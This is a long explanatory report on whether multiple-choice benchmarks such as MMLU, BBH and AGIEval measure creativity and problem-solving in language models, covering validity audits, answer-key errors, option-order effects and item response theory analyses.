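# Do multiple-choice knowledge benchmarks measure creativity and problem-solving in language models, and what could measure them instead?

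## What the benchmarks ask, and what creativity and problem-solving mean

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, which lets it answer questions, write prose and produce code. Developers compare models by testing them under similar conditions on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers. An aggregate benchmark pools many tasks and reports one average score. Three aggregate benchmarks have been prominent in the field. Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) has exam-style questions in 57 subjects, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) has 23 sets of puzzles and language tasks, and AGIEval has questions from real exams such as the American SAT.

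Practitioners widely read the MMLU score as a unified measure of general capability, as Paquin and Jain observe in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the score more modestly in *MMLU* as an indicator of general knowledge, and notes that many of the questions need only recall, the application of a definition or some light reasoning. *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, by Ananya, quotes a warning from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell that beating people on a benchmark named after a general ability is not the same as beating them at the ability. A reader might easily take a high average to include creativity and problem-solving, but whether it does depends first on what the questions are.

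### MMLU, BBH and AGIEval

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU because older tests were no longer informative. Models had reached human level on two popular sets of language tasks within about a year of each one's release. The models were also learning from all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites, but few tests covered the specialised knowledge in that material. MMLU was meant to measure what a model had learned in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text.

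Students gathered the questions by hand from free sources online, among them practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US Medical Licensing Examination. The subjects run from elementary mathematics to professional law. Users of the test now count 14,042 questions in the part that produces the score (the original paper gives 14,079), with at least 100 in every subject. Each has four options. A question in the same style would be:

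> In the long run, a firm in a perfectly competitive market earns (A) a monopoly profit, (B) zero economic profit, (C) a guaranteed loss, (D) the same profit as its largest rival.

The answer is B, which anyone who has taken an economics course will probably remember. In the original procedure, the tester shows the model up to five solved examples and then the new question, followed by "Answer:". The tester takes whichever of the four letters the model rates as most probable as its answer, so the model does not have to write anything. The score is the percentage of correct answers, and random guessing scores 25% on average. Online crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, using the 95th-percentile scores of real exam-takers where available and educated guesses for the other exams. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model,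 scored 43.9%.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that a high score requires "extensive world knowledge and problem solving ability", but their results show that a model can have knowledge without being able to solve problems with it. GPT-3 could correctly complete a sentence listing the order of operations in arithmetic, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Nine of its ten worst subjects were scientific or mathematical and involved calculation.

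BBH has a different ancestry. Its parent, BIG-bench, was a communal project in which 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks. In 2022 Mirac Suzgun and colleagues cut this down to the tasks that still defeated the models of the day. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, sets out the rule: they kept a task if no language model had outscored the average human rater on it, if it had more than 100 examples, and if a program could mark the answers, either as multiple choice or by exact match with a key. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists two further exclusions, for tasks with more than three subtasks and tasks without a human score to compare against. What remained was 23 tasks and 6,511 questions. One task requires the model to name the shape that a piece of drawing code produces, another to spot which of two remarks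 is sarcastic. A question in the style of the logical tasks would be:

> Ana tells the truth. Ben says that Ana lies. Carla says that Ben lies. Does Carla tell the truth?

She does, and no stored fact about the world helps in working that out. Some BBH tasks, such as putting words in alphabetical order, also require a written answer and offer no options. However, the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that closed in 2025, presented every BBH task it used as multiple choice, with between two and nineteen options. Kearns also found four of the original tasks missing from its results for some models. BBH scores from different testers may therefore not come from quite the same test.

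Suzgun and colleagues chose tasks because models failed them in 2022. This is a sensible way to find hard questions, but it is not a theory of reasoning or a sample of the problems people face. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) later went through the 23 tasks and concluded that solving them would take at least eleven broad skills, including arithmetic, a grasp of time and space, deduction and a sense of humour.

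AGIEval came from Microsoft. Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *AGIEval*, objected that existing benchmarks relied on artificial datasets, and turned instead to examinations that people sit for real stakes. Their 8,062 questions, in English and Chinese, fall into 20 tasks. The sources include the SAT, the Chinese college entrance examination (the Gaokao), the American law school admission test (the LSAT), the Chinese lawyers' and civil service examinations, and American school mathematics contests. Most questions offer options. The contest questions and one set of Gaokao mathematics questions, 1,118 in all, require the model to supply the answer itself. An item in the contest style, though easier than most, would be:

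> How many positive whole numbers divide 360 exactly?

A solver who factorises 360 into 2³ × 3² × 5 can count its divisors by multiplying the number of choices for each exponent, 4 × 3 × 2 = 24.

The phrase "multiple-choice knowledge test" therefore fits MMLU well, but BBH and AGIEval only in part. Few BBH tasks depend much on specialist knowledge, and some are not multiple-choice. In AGIEval, 2,000 questions come from the Chinese lawyers' examination and require a good deal of legal knowledge, while about 2,300 come from the LSAT and the civil service logic papers and provide most of the information needed to answer them. A finding about MMLU may therefore not apply to BBH or AGIEval.

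All three, however, leave out work that is hard to mark. Hendrycks and colleagues considered testing free writing but decided against it because it is notoriously hard to evaluate and has no standard metric. BBH excluded every task that a program could not mark. Zhong and colleagues deleted all the subjective questions from their exams, since those need a human expert to score them. These decisions were reasonable for anyone who wanted cheap, repeatable scores, but each removed the part of an exam where a candidate could have produced something not already in the answer key.

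Zhong and colleagues nevertheless make the strongest claim of the three about creativity. They write that mathematics contests challenge students' "mathematical abilities, creativity, and problem-solving skills", and that including them lets a tester evaluate whether models can generate novel solutions. A contest problem can call for an inventive approach, but AGIEval scores only the final answer. An ingenious argument, a routine one and a lucky guess all earn the same mark if they reach the correct answer.

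Average scores are also hard to interpret, partly because benchmarks calculate them differently. MMLU's average weights every question equally, so subjects with more questions count for more. AGIEval's headline figure weights every task equally, so 118 fill-in questions count for as much as 1,000 law questions. GPT-4's average on AGIEval was 58.4% when it reasoned step by step without examples, against 67% for the average human candidate. That average included 95% on SAT mathematics and 15.3% on the fill-in Gaokao mathematics. The average alone doesn't show whether a model is mediocre at every task or very good at some and very bad at others.

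### The harder successors

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built MMLU-Pro by discarding the MMLU questions that most of a panel of small models could answer, adding new science problems and raising the number of options from four to as many as ten. It has 12,032 questions in 14 fields, and GPT-4o scored 72.6% on it, compared with 87.4% on MMLU. Expert reviewers also removed proofs and open-ended questions as unsuitable for the multiple-choice format, so MMLU-Pro is harder than MMLU but no more open-ended.

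BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) replaces each BBH task with a longer, harder related task, such as sorting words by an alphabet in which two letters are swapped. Kazemi and colleagues score it with a harmonic mean, the number of tasks divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the task scores, so failing even a few tasks sharply lowers a model's total. By this measure, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored 6.8%, below Gemini 2.0 Flash at 9.8%, although R1 answered more questions correctly.

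### Current scores

Models have little room left to improve on MMLU-Pro, the hardest of the MMLU family. Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that tests models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first on 1 September 2026 with 92.38%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 91.59%. The fiftieth model scored 86.04%. When fifty models are within about six points of one another near the top of the scale, the test is saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models from the merely good ones. Vals AI has stopped running MMLU-Pro on new models for that reason. Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, also removed it from version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

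The older benchmarks saturated sooner. Wang and colleagues found that the leading models of early and mid 2024 clustered between 86% and 87% on MMLU, barely above GPT-4's score in March 2023. Kazemi and colleagues reported that the best models scored above 90% on BBH by early 2025, and that the latest reports on new models had already stopped including it. Laboratories now advertise other abilities. Anthropic, for example, lists software engineering, agentic search (in which the model plans and carries out its own searches), computer use and real-world professional work among the areas it tested for Claude Opus 5.

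The figures in the original AGIEval and BBEH papers are too old to show how well a frontier model of late 2026 performs. GPT-4's best average on AGIEval, 61.3%, dates from 2023. The best BBEH result that Kazemi and colleagues reported, 44.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini, dates from February 2025. Newer models have long since overtaken that generation, so the score is not evidence of a present limit.

The tests are still used to evaluate base models, which have had pretraining but not yet the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) explains that base models need tests that don't depend on following instructions, and that MMLU and MMLU-Pro are such tests. *No Second Run* (November 2026) still includes MMLU-Pro, BBH and the English part of AGIEval among its base-model tests. Base models' scores do spread out. The small open models in *Think Twice* (2026)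 range from 18% to 60% on English AGIEval, and those in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) range from 64% to 80% on BBH.

If the strongest models all get nearly the same score on a test, their scores cannot explain why one of them writes better stories or finds better proofs than another. Evidence that an average score correlates with some other ability therefore has to come mostly from groups of models whose scores differ widely, which in practice means older models, smaller ones, or both.

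### Creativity and problem-solving

Psychologists commonly call a piece of work creative if it is both novel and appropriate to the task. By this definition, a random string of words is usually not creative, even if it is novel, and neither is a correct proof copied from a textbook. An idea can also be new to the person who has it but already known to everyone else. This makes novelty hard to judge in language models, because they are trained on so much text that it is often unclear whether an apparently new idea was already in it.

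Divergent thinking is producing many different answers to an open question, such as how to hold a door open without a doorstop. Convergent thinking is finding the one answer that fits all the conditions, such as working out from five clues who sits where at a table. Creative work usually takes both. For example, an engineer designing a footbridge sketches several possibilities and then rejects those that would cost too much or fall down.

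BBH's logic puzzles are convergent tasks, and so are many of the mathematics questions in MMLU and AGIEval. None of the three benchmarks contains a divergent task, because a divergent task has no answer key. Multiple-choice questions also require less convergent thinking, because the options narrow the possible answers to a handful that includes the right one.

Problem-solving is reaching a goal when the method for reaching it is not given. On this definition, whether a question is a problem depends on who is answering it. For example, one of MMLU's sample questions gives the exchange rates between imaginary units called daps, yaps and baps, and requires the solver to convert 42 baps into daps. This is a problem for a pupil who has never seen a chain of conversions, but an exercise for one who has practised them.

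Exams for people avoid this problem because teachers know roughly what the candidates have studied. Nobody outside the developer knows this about a model, and sometimes the developer doesn't either. The training data may have included the method, a close variant of the question, or the question itself (contamination). BBEH partly addresses this by using invented alphabets and newly defined arithmetic operations, for which remembered answers are of little use. But these questions still state the rules to follow, and much of the difficulty is in applying them accurately over many steps. A long calculation by a known procedure can be very hard without being problem-solving in the sense used here.

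MMLU may still be related to both abilities. A person who knows no chemistry will not invent a useful catalyst, and people who do well in exams may well tend to do well at other intellectual work. Whether something similar holds for models is a factual question, of a kind psychologists have long dealt with.

### When a score counts as evidence of an ability

The central idea is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures. In many countries, for example, learner drivers take a multiple-choice theory test on road signs, stopping distances and rights of way, and then a practical test in a car with an examiner. If a government wanted to save money by abolishing the practical test and ranking drivers by their theory marks, it would have to show that those marks measure how well people drive.

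The theory test would need convergent validity, which is agreement with other measures of the same ability. Learners with high theory marks should also do well in a simulator or with an examiner. It would need discriminant validity, which is distinctness from measures of other abilities. If theory marks followed history marks as closely as they followed simulator performance, the test might be measuring careful reading or diligent revision and very little about driving. It would also need predictive validity, which is success in forecasting real driving outcomes, perhaps the number of accidents over the next five years.

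The usual evidence for all three is a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means that the paired scores fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. A high correlation does not show that the scores measure the same thing or that one causes the other.

Kearns applies the same reasoning to models. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. But if models' mathematics scores correlate just as strongly with their scores on geography or history trivia, the tester has found something like general benchmark performance and has no grounds for claiming a separate mathematical ability. People forget this discriminant half of the test, which is also likely to be harder to pass with language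 models because a larger model tends to be better at nearly everything.

Benchmark makers do not always look for such evidence. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence for construct validity, and 35.2% compared the new benchmark with others for similar abilities. Most articles defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested. Exact matching, which a program can do, provided at least part of the score in 81.3% of the benchmarks, while 13% used human ratings.

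A test can also predict something without measuring it. Marks on a driving theory test might predict accidents quite well simply because conscientious people both revise for tests and keep their distance from the car in front. An insurer could use those marks, but the government could not conclude that a learner with full marks knows how to drive. If a coaching school began to drill its pupils on the theory questions alone, the marks would stop predicting accidents too. MMLU and similar benchmarks may likewise predict creativity and problem-solving without measuring them, because model size and training quality could improve both the scores and those abilities.

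Two claims about aggregate scores therefore need separate tests. The first is that a model demonstrates creativity or problem-solving by averaging a high score on MMLU, BBH or AGIEval. For that to be true, the questions would have to require those abilities, and the scores would have to correlate more strongly with other measures of those abilities than with anything else. The second, weaker claim is that a high average predicts creativity or problem-solving, whatever the questions contain. If that is true, someone choosing between two models for inventive work would do well to pick the one with the higher score.

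## Audits and experiments on the questions and the answer format

If a high average on MMLU, BBH or AGIEval demonstrates creativity or problem-solving, it should be hard to get that average without those abilities. Researchers have checked this by hiding the question or the options, shuffling the options, rechecking the answer key, and stopping models from reasoning before they answer.

The cheapest way to score without any ability is to guess. Suppose a test-taker knows a share p of the answers and picks at random among k options on the rest. The expected accuracy is p + (1 − p)/k, and solving for p gives the usual correction for guessing:

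p = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

With four options, an accuracy of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60, or 60%, after correction for guessing. With ten options, it becomes about 67%. Low scores fall the most, and GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU becomes about 25%. The correction never changes the order of models on a single test with a fixed number of options, but it can change their order on an average of tests with different numbers of options. It also assumes that anyone who guesses knows nothing about the question. Someone who can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time, and the formula will count some of those lucky guesses as knowledge.

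### Hiding the question

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, without seeing the questions. They tested it on items kept out of its training. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is about 10%. After the correction for guessing, those scores are roughly 19% and 34%.

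So the harder test's options reveal more about the right answers. This is probably because Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write MMLU-Pro's extra wrong answers, and machine-written wrong answers seem to differ from right ones in ways that a classifier can learn. The same method scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU in which a model had written all the questions and options. Correcting a test does not reliably reduce these cues either. GoldenSwag, a corrected version of the older commonsense test HellaSwag, was designed partly to reduce them, but the trained classifier scored 93% on it, against 87% on the original.

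However, a model that sees the question as well as the options may not use these cues. The classifier was trained specifically to use them, and without that training the same Qwen model scored only 23% on the MMLU-Pro options. Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested this more directly in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, using a contrast set, which is a collection of matched questions meant to expose a model that relies on the options. The set had 820 questions from six commonsense datasets, and the 12 models tested showed no reliance on the options alone when they could also see the question. This is reassuring about leaderboard ranks, but less so for MMLU-Pro, which was not among the six datasets.

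A model can sometimes reason its way to the right answer without seeing the question. *BenchMarker* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives the example of a soda can listed beside Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink. Or it might notice that the other three do not degrade, infer that the missing question is about recycling, and choose the can for that reason. To separate the two cases, the toolkit has three strong models answer from the options alone and then reconstruct the question. It reports a harmful shortcut only when the models choose correctly but reconstruct the wrong question.

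*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found both kinds of behaviour in models' written reasoning, and that more reasoning raised options-only accuracy very little. Reconstructing a hidden question from four candidate answers takes modest problem-solving, arguably more than many MMLU questions require, but it isn't the ability the question's author meant to test.

### Hiding the options

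The opposite experiment keeps the question and removes the options. In answer matching, the model under test writes a free-form answer, and a second model decides whether it means the same thing as the reference answer. This is easier than judging without a reference, where the second model has to work out for itself whether the answer is right.

Chandak and colleagues first tried the method on difficult problems from MATH, a set of mathematics questions whose free-form answers a program can mark reliably. They used Scott's π to measure how well each marking method agreed with the program. Scott's π has the same form as the correction for guessing: observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

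A multiple-choice version of the same problems scored only 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the multiple-choice test credited the model with solving a problem that it could not solve unaided. A matching model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97. DeepSeek V3, which is about 400 times larger, scored 0.72 when judging without the reference answer and 0.98 with it.

In the same experiment, Chandak and colleagues also showed the model each option separately and had it judge whether that option was correct. Accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but π was only 0.43. An average score can therefore be nearly right even when the method often credits the wrong questions.

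They then studied MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Human graders checked 800 model answers and kept only the questions that made sense without options and had a single correct answer. This left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond. Good matching models agreed with the graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Without options, scores on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20%, and the best model in the study reached 60%. That figure is for models from mid-2025 and doesn't show how well the best current models would score.

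The changes in rank are more lasting evidence. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably in the MMLU-Pro rankings when models had to write their answers, while several of OpenAI's chat models rose. Someone who picks a model by its multiple-choice score may therefore pick the wrong one even for plain factual questions.

Removing questions unsuitable for answer matching cut the datasets by more than half and left a higher proportion of science and mathematics questions. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. They also say that the method does not suit translation, summarisation, proofs or code, where many different responses can be correct.

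### Shuffling the options

A test-taker who knows the answer will choose it whether it appears under A or D. In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) tested ten open models on MMLU and on two versions with the answer options shuffled. They counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in both the original order and a shuffled one. By that count, Llama 3 70B Instruct fell from 80.3% to 75.3% (a relative drop of 6.2%), and Falcon 40B Instruct fell from 54.7% to 39.8% (27.2%).

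Guessing alone would lower the score on this measure, which counts a question only if the model answers it correctly in both the original order and the changed one. A model that knows 60% of the answers to four-option questions and guesses the rest scores 70% on a single run. It would guess correctly both times on only one in sixteen of the remaining questions, so its score across both runs would be 62.5%. The same calculation gives 75.4% for Llama 3 70B Instruct, almost exactly what Gupta and colleagues observed. For Falcon it gives 43.4%, but they observed 39.8%, which suggests that the position of the options affected some of Falcon's answers.

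Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, found a cleaner way to separate unstable answers from a preference for particular letters. They tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks and asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once under each letter. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changes between rotations. The positional skew is how unevenly the answers to those questions fall on the letters. Ok and colleagues proved that

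letter bias = flip rate × positional skew

where letter bias is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers. The reason is simple. If a model sticks to one option through all the rotations, its answers land once on every letter and cannot tilt the totals.

More accurate models flipped less often, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate. Flips were also more common when a model's top two options were close in probability. In 15.4% of comparisons between two models on a benchmark, the rotation determined which one scored higher. Combining each order with its reverse cut this share to 10.6% and raised accuracy by 2.8 points. But it also added 6.2 points to the share of questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer every time.

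The order of the answer choices probably matters little to the strongest models on questions they find easy. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, 1,037 past LSAT questions with the choices in their original order and again with them shuffled. GPT-5 scored 98.8% and 98.7%. Two small models averaged about 57% and 63% in both orders, but each answered 25% to 30% of the questions correctly in only one of the two orders.

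*Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports less stable scores on GPQA Diamond, where most of the reasoning models tested scored lower with shuffled options than with a fixed order. The two results are compatible if the models were less confident in their GPQA answers, since uncertain answers are more likely to change when the options are reordered.

The wording of the prompt also affects scores. Wang and colleagues tried 24 reasonable prompts and found that MMLU scores typically varied by 4 to 5 points, and in one case by almost 11. On MMLU-Pro, scores usually varied by about 2 points.

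### Checking the answer key

None of these experiments tested whether the answer key was correct. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts re-examine 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The experts found errors in more than 9% of the 5,700 questions. After adjusting for the different sizes of the subjects, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. They published the annotated questions as MMLU-Redux.

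The faults were unclear questions, garbled options, no correct option or more than one, and wrong letters in the key. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of its sampled questions. In one of them, the official answer for preventing Ebola outbreaks is to send the American army to West Africa. In a formal logic question, a formula with brackets is marked correct and the equivalent formula without them is marked wrong. An econometrics question refers to "equation 16", which is missing.

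Gema and colleagues report that removing the faulty questions changes how the models rank. On virology, Llama 3.1 405B went from 16th place to first. That jump overstates the effect, because the original ranking covers dozens of models and the new one only ten. Also, after 57 of the 100 questions were removed, the ten models' scores on the remaining 43 ranged from 0.86 to 0.93. That corresponds to between 37 and 40 correct answers, a difference too small to rank the models by.

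In professional law and formal logic, models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. A model has no legitimate way to arrive at a wrong official answer, so Gema and colleagues suggest that some models may have memorised it in training. In other subjects, we learn little from faulty answer keys about which ability MMLU measures, but they limit how precisely it can measure any ability. This matters most near the top of the scale, where a point or two separates the leading models.

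### Letting the model reason first

If a test calls for reasoning, a model should do better when it can work through a question before answering. Wang and colleagues compared direct answers with step-by-step answers on both versions of MMLU. The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, when models reasoned step by step.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.5 | +19.1 |
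| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.2 | +15.3 |
| Phi-3 Medium | +1.4 | +8.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | −3.9 | +3.9 |
| Gemma 7B | −3.6 | +6.7 |

Reasoning barely raised scores on MMLU and sometimes lowered them, as one would expect if most questions test recall. It raised every model's score on MMLU-Pro, and Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the newer test assesses deeper and more complex reasoning.

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected results from more than 100 papers and ran 14 models on 20 datasets. They found that step-by-step reasoning helped mainly with mathematics and formal logic. They then split the MMLU questions by whether the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from step-by-step reasoning on MMLU, and for most of the gain on MMLU-Pro. The larger gain on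 MMLU-Pro may therefore reflect its greater share of calculation more than a general need for reasoning.

Sprague and colleagues also tested which part of the work the written steps improve. On mathematics and logic problems, they had models first write a formal plan, such as a short Python program, that would solve the problem. The model then either answered directly from the plan or worked through it step by step. In a third condition, ordinary software ran the plan. Most of the improvement came from working through the plan rather than from having one, and the software usually did better than the model working step by step.

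This matters for problem-solving because the model has to find a method when it writes the plan, while running the plan takes careful work through its steps. A test full of long calculations by familiar methods can therefore show a large gain from step-by-step reasoning. MMLU-Pro tests more than careful calculation, though. Wang and colleagues had experts examine 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes on it, and the experts attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to calculation errors.

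Prompts told the models in these comparisons to reason. Developers have since trained models to reason at length, and the benefit now extends beyond equations. Ku switched off this thinking in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the only two models in the study that allowed it. Accuracy on the 1,037 LSAT questions fell by 3.4 percentage points for GPT-5 and 2.5 for Claude Opus 4. Claude's losses were almost entirely on the logical reasoning questions, which present short arguments in ordinary English, rather than on reading comprehension. Although these drops are small in percentage points, thinking removed about three-quarters of GPT-5's errors, raising its score from 95.5% to 98.8%.

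### Choosing, producing and the fixed key

Critics of multiple choice object that choosing an answer is not the same as producing one. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) cite evidence that models are inconsistent between the two, so a model that picks good answers may not write good ones. They add that teachers find it hard to write multiple-choice questions that go beyond recalling, understanding and applying knowledge to analysing, evaluating or creating it.

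People also rarely give models tasks that resemble multiple-choice questions. Balepur and colleagues estimate that only about 7% of queries in one collection of ChatGPT conversations ask the model to evaluate or compare things, yet 79% of the tasks on the OpenLLM Leaderboard were multiple choice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the multiple-choice format of their benchmark, MMLU-Pro, may capture creative responses less well than open-ended answers would.

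The other complaint is that a fixed key can credit only the answers that its author foresaw. Balepur and colleagues give the example of a commonsense question that asks whether Ash, who has passed a test after failing it the first time, will feel relieved, accomplished or proud. The keyed answer is "accomplished", but people rated another option as more plausible. In a study that Balepur and colleagues cite, people preferred an officially wrong option on more than 20% of commonsense questions.

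Exam questions can also have correct answers that the key doesn't list. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra options meant to be wrong for MMLU-Pro, reviewers removed 1,953 options from the MMLU questions because they were correct. A careful editor can fix this in an exam, but testers of creative work hope to find good answers that nobody foresaw, and a fixed key would mark those wrong.

Multiple-choice questions can test hard thinking. The LSAT, for example, has five options per question and demands careful inference. Ku also used the 77 questions of the April 2025 LSAT, published after all eight models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised them. Kimi K2 Thinking answered every one correctly. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning wrote the same kind of long reasoning text but scored 55.8%, so having five options did not make the questions easy for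 it.

This is good evidence that answering multiple-choice questions can involve convergent thinking, and AGIEval includes LSAT questions. It is less clearly evidence of problem-solving, because LSAT questions come in familiar types and preparation books teach a method for each.

Removing the options still leaves a fixed answer key. AGIEval's free-answer contest questions each have only one correct value, and answer matching compares free text with a single reference answer. If a question asks for any network of points and lines that contains a loop, there are endless correct answers. Nearly all of them would fail to match the reference, although checking directly for a loop is easy. For measuring creativity, then, whether a test offers options matters less than whether the marking method gives credit to good answers that nobody wrote down beforehand.

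### Repairing the format

Balepur and colleagues would keep multiple choice for testing comprehension and objective facts, which they think it suits. They also think benchmark makers could fix many of its faults by borrowing from a century of educational testing. Examiners use written rules to catch ambiguous questions and implausible wrong answers. They also keep writing new questions, which would make a model less likely to have seen the test in training. Item response theory, which jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability, can identify questions that are broken or too easy. Researchers have since applied it to MMLU.

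Scoring can also deter guessing. Negative marking deducts points for wrong answers but not for blanks. If each question has four options and a wrong answer loses a third of a point, a model that gets 70 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong scores 70 − 10 = 60, the same as under the correction for guessing. With a heavier penalty, a model does better to leave a question blank when unsure, so the score also depends on how well it can identify questions it is likely to get wrong. Balepur and colleagues suggest two other methods, in which models give a probability for each option or rule out options until they are no longer sure.

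To address the complaint about choosing, they propose short written answers, much as in answer matching, and asking models to explain their choices. In their example, a model is asked what heat, light and sound are all forms of. It selects "fuel", but its explanation correctly calls them forms of energy. An examiner who reads the explanation can tell that the mistake was in choosing the letter rather than in the underlying fact. A good explanation could also earn partial credit for an answer that the key rejects, so scoring would depend a little less on the fixed key. However, someone has to grade the explanations, and benchmark makers chose multiple choice to avoid that work.

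These repairs take effort, but many benchmark makers skip much simpler precautions. Of the articles Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but just 53.4% gave evidence of validity and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Uncertainty estimates are easy to add. For a score of 93% on the 43 sound virology questions in MMLU-Redux, the usual formula gives a margin of error of nearly eight points either way, a range wide enough to include the scores of all ten models in that ranking.

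The percentages in the review are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52, which is only moderate.

Bean and colleagues also found that 12.3% of the benchmarks took their questions solely from readily available material, and that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Exam papers are convenient, but examiners write them with human limitations in mind. For example, a mathematics contest that forbids calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a model's score on it would not predict how accurately the model calculates with larger numbers.

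## Statistical studies of what benchmark scores share

Another way to find out what a test measures is to look at which models get which questions right. If the models that do well on law questions also do well on chemistry, the two subjects may draw on the same ability, but they probably don't if many models are good at one and poor at the other. Public leaderboards hold the answers of thousands of models, so researchers can apply the statistical methods that psychologists developed for exams and intelligence tests.

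### Item response theory

A plain average gives a hard question the same weight as an easy one. With item response theory, a researcher instead estimates difficulty and ability together from the full table of right and wrong answers. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model of ability θ answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale as ability, so a model whose ability equals b has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability.

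If a question has difficulty b = 0.5 and discrimination a = 1.5, then a(θ − b) is 1.5 for a model with ability θ = 1.5. Since e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, the model's chance of answering correctly, P, is 1/1.22, or 82%. A model with ability −0.5 has an 18% chance. If the discrimination were only 0.3, their chances would be 57% and 43%, and the question would barely distinguish them. A three-parameter version adds a floor for guessing. With four options, the floor is 25%, which raises the weaker model's chance from 18% to 39% when a = 1.5.

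Paquin and Jain fitted the two-parameter version to the answers of 1,000 open-weight models (models anyone can download) on all 14,042 MMLU questions, about 14 million answers. Their difficulty estimates are very stable, with a correlation of 0.99 between estimates made separately from two random groups of 500 models.

The difficulty estimates also reflect errors in the answer key. Questions that MMLU-Redux's expert reviewers had flagged as faulty had an average difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the others they had checked. If both kinds of question had a discrimination of 1, a model of ability 0 would have a 13% chance of matching the key on a typical faulty question and a 52% chance on a typical sound one. The 13% is below the 25% expected from random guessing, as would happen if models often chose the correct option and the key marked it wrong.

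### Does MMLU mainly measure retrieval?

Paquin and Jain's main claim is that the MMLU average primarily measures how well a model retrieves facts rather than how well it reasons. If so, a high average would be poor evidence of problem-solving. But their own checks weaken much of the argument for this claim.

They divided the questions as MMLU's designers had, into 19 subjects in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) (3,153 questions) and 38 other subjects (10,889 questions). Their working assumption was that STEM questions rely more on reasoning and the others more on recall. They admit that the division is rough, since college biology counts as STEM and formal logic doesn't. They then treated each model as having two abilities, one for each group of subjects, and estimated a correlation of 0.965 between the two across models.

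Paquin and Jain stress that this is below 1, and two abilities did predict answers withheld from the fitting better than one. But the improvement is minute. It raises the probability that the statistical model gives to the actual outcome by an average of about 0.03% per answer. With 703,696 withheld answers, even a trivial difference is easy to detect. For 83.5% of the language models, the two abilities were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. The exceptions included models tuned for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, whose ability in STEM was 0.88 standard deviations higher than its ability elsewhere.

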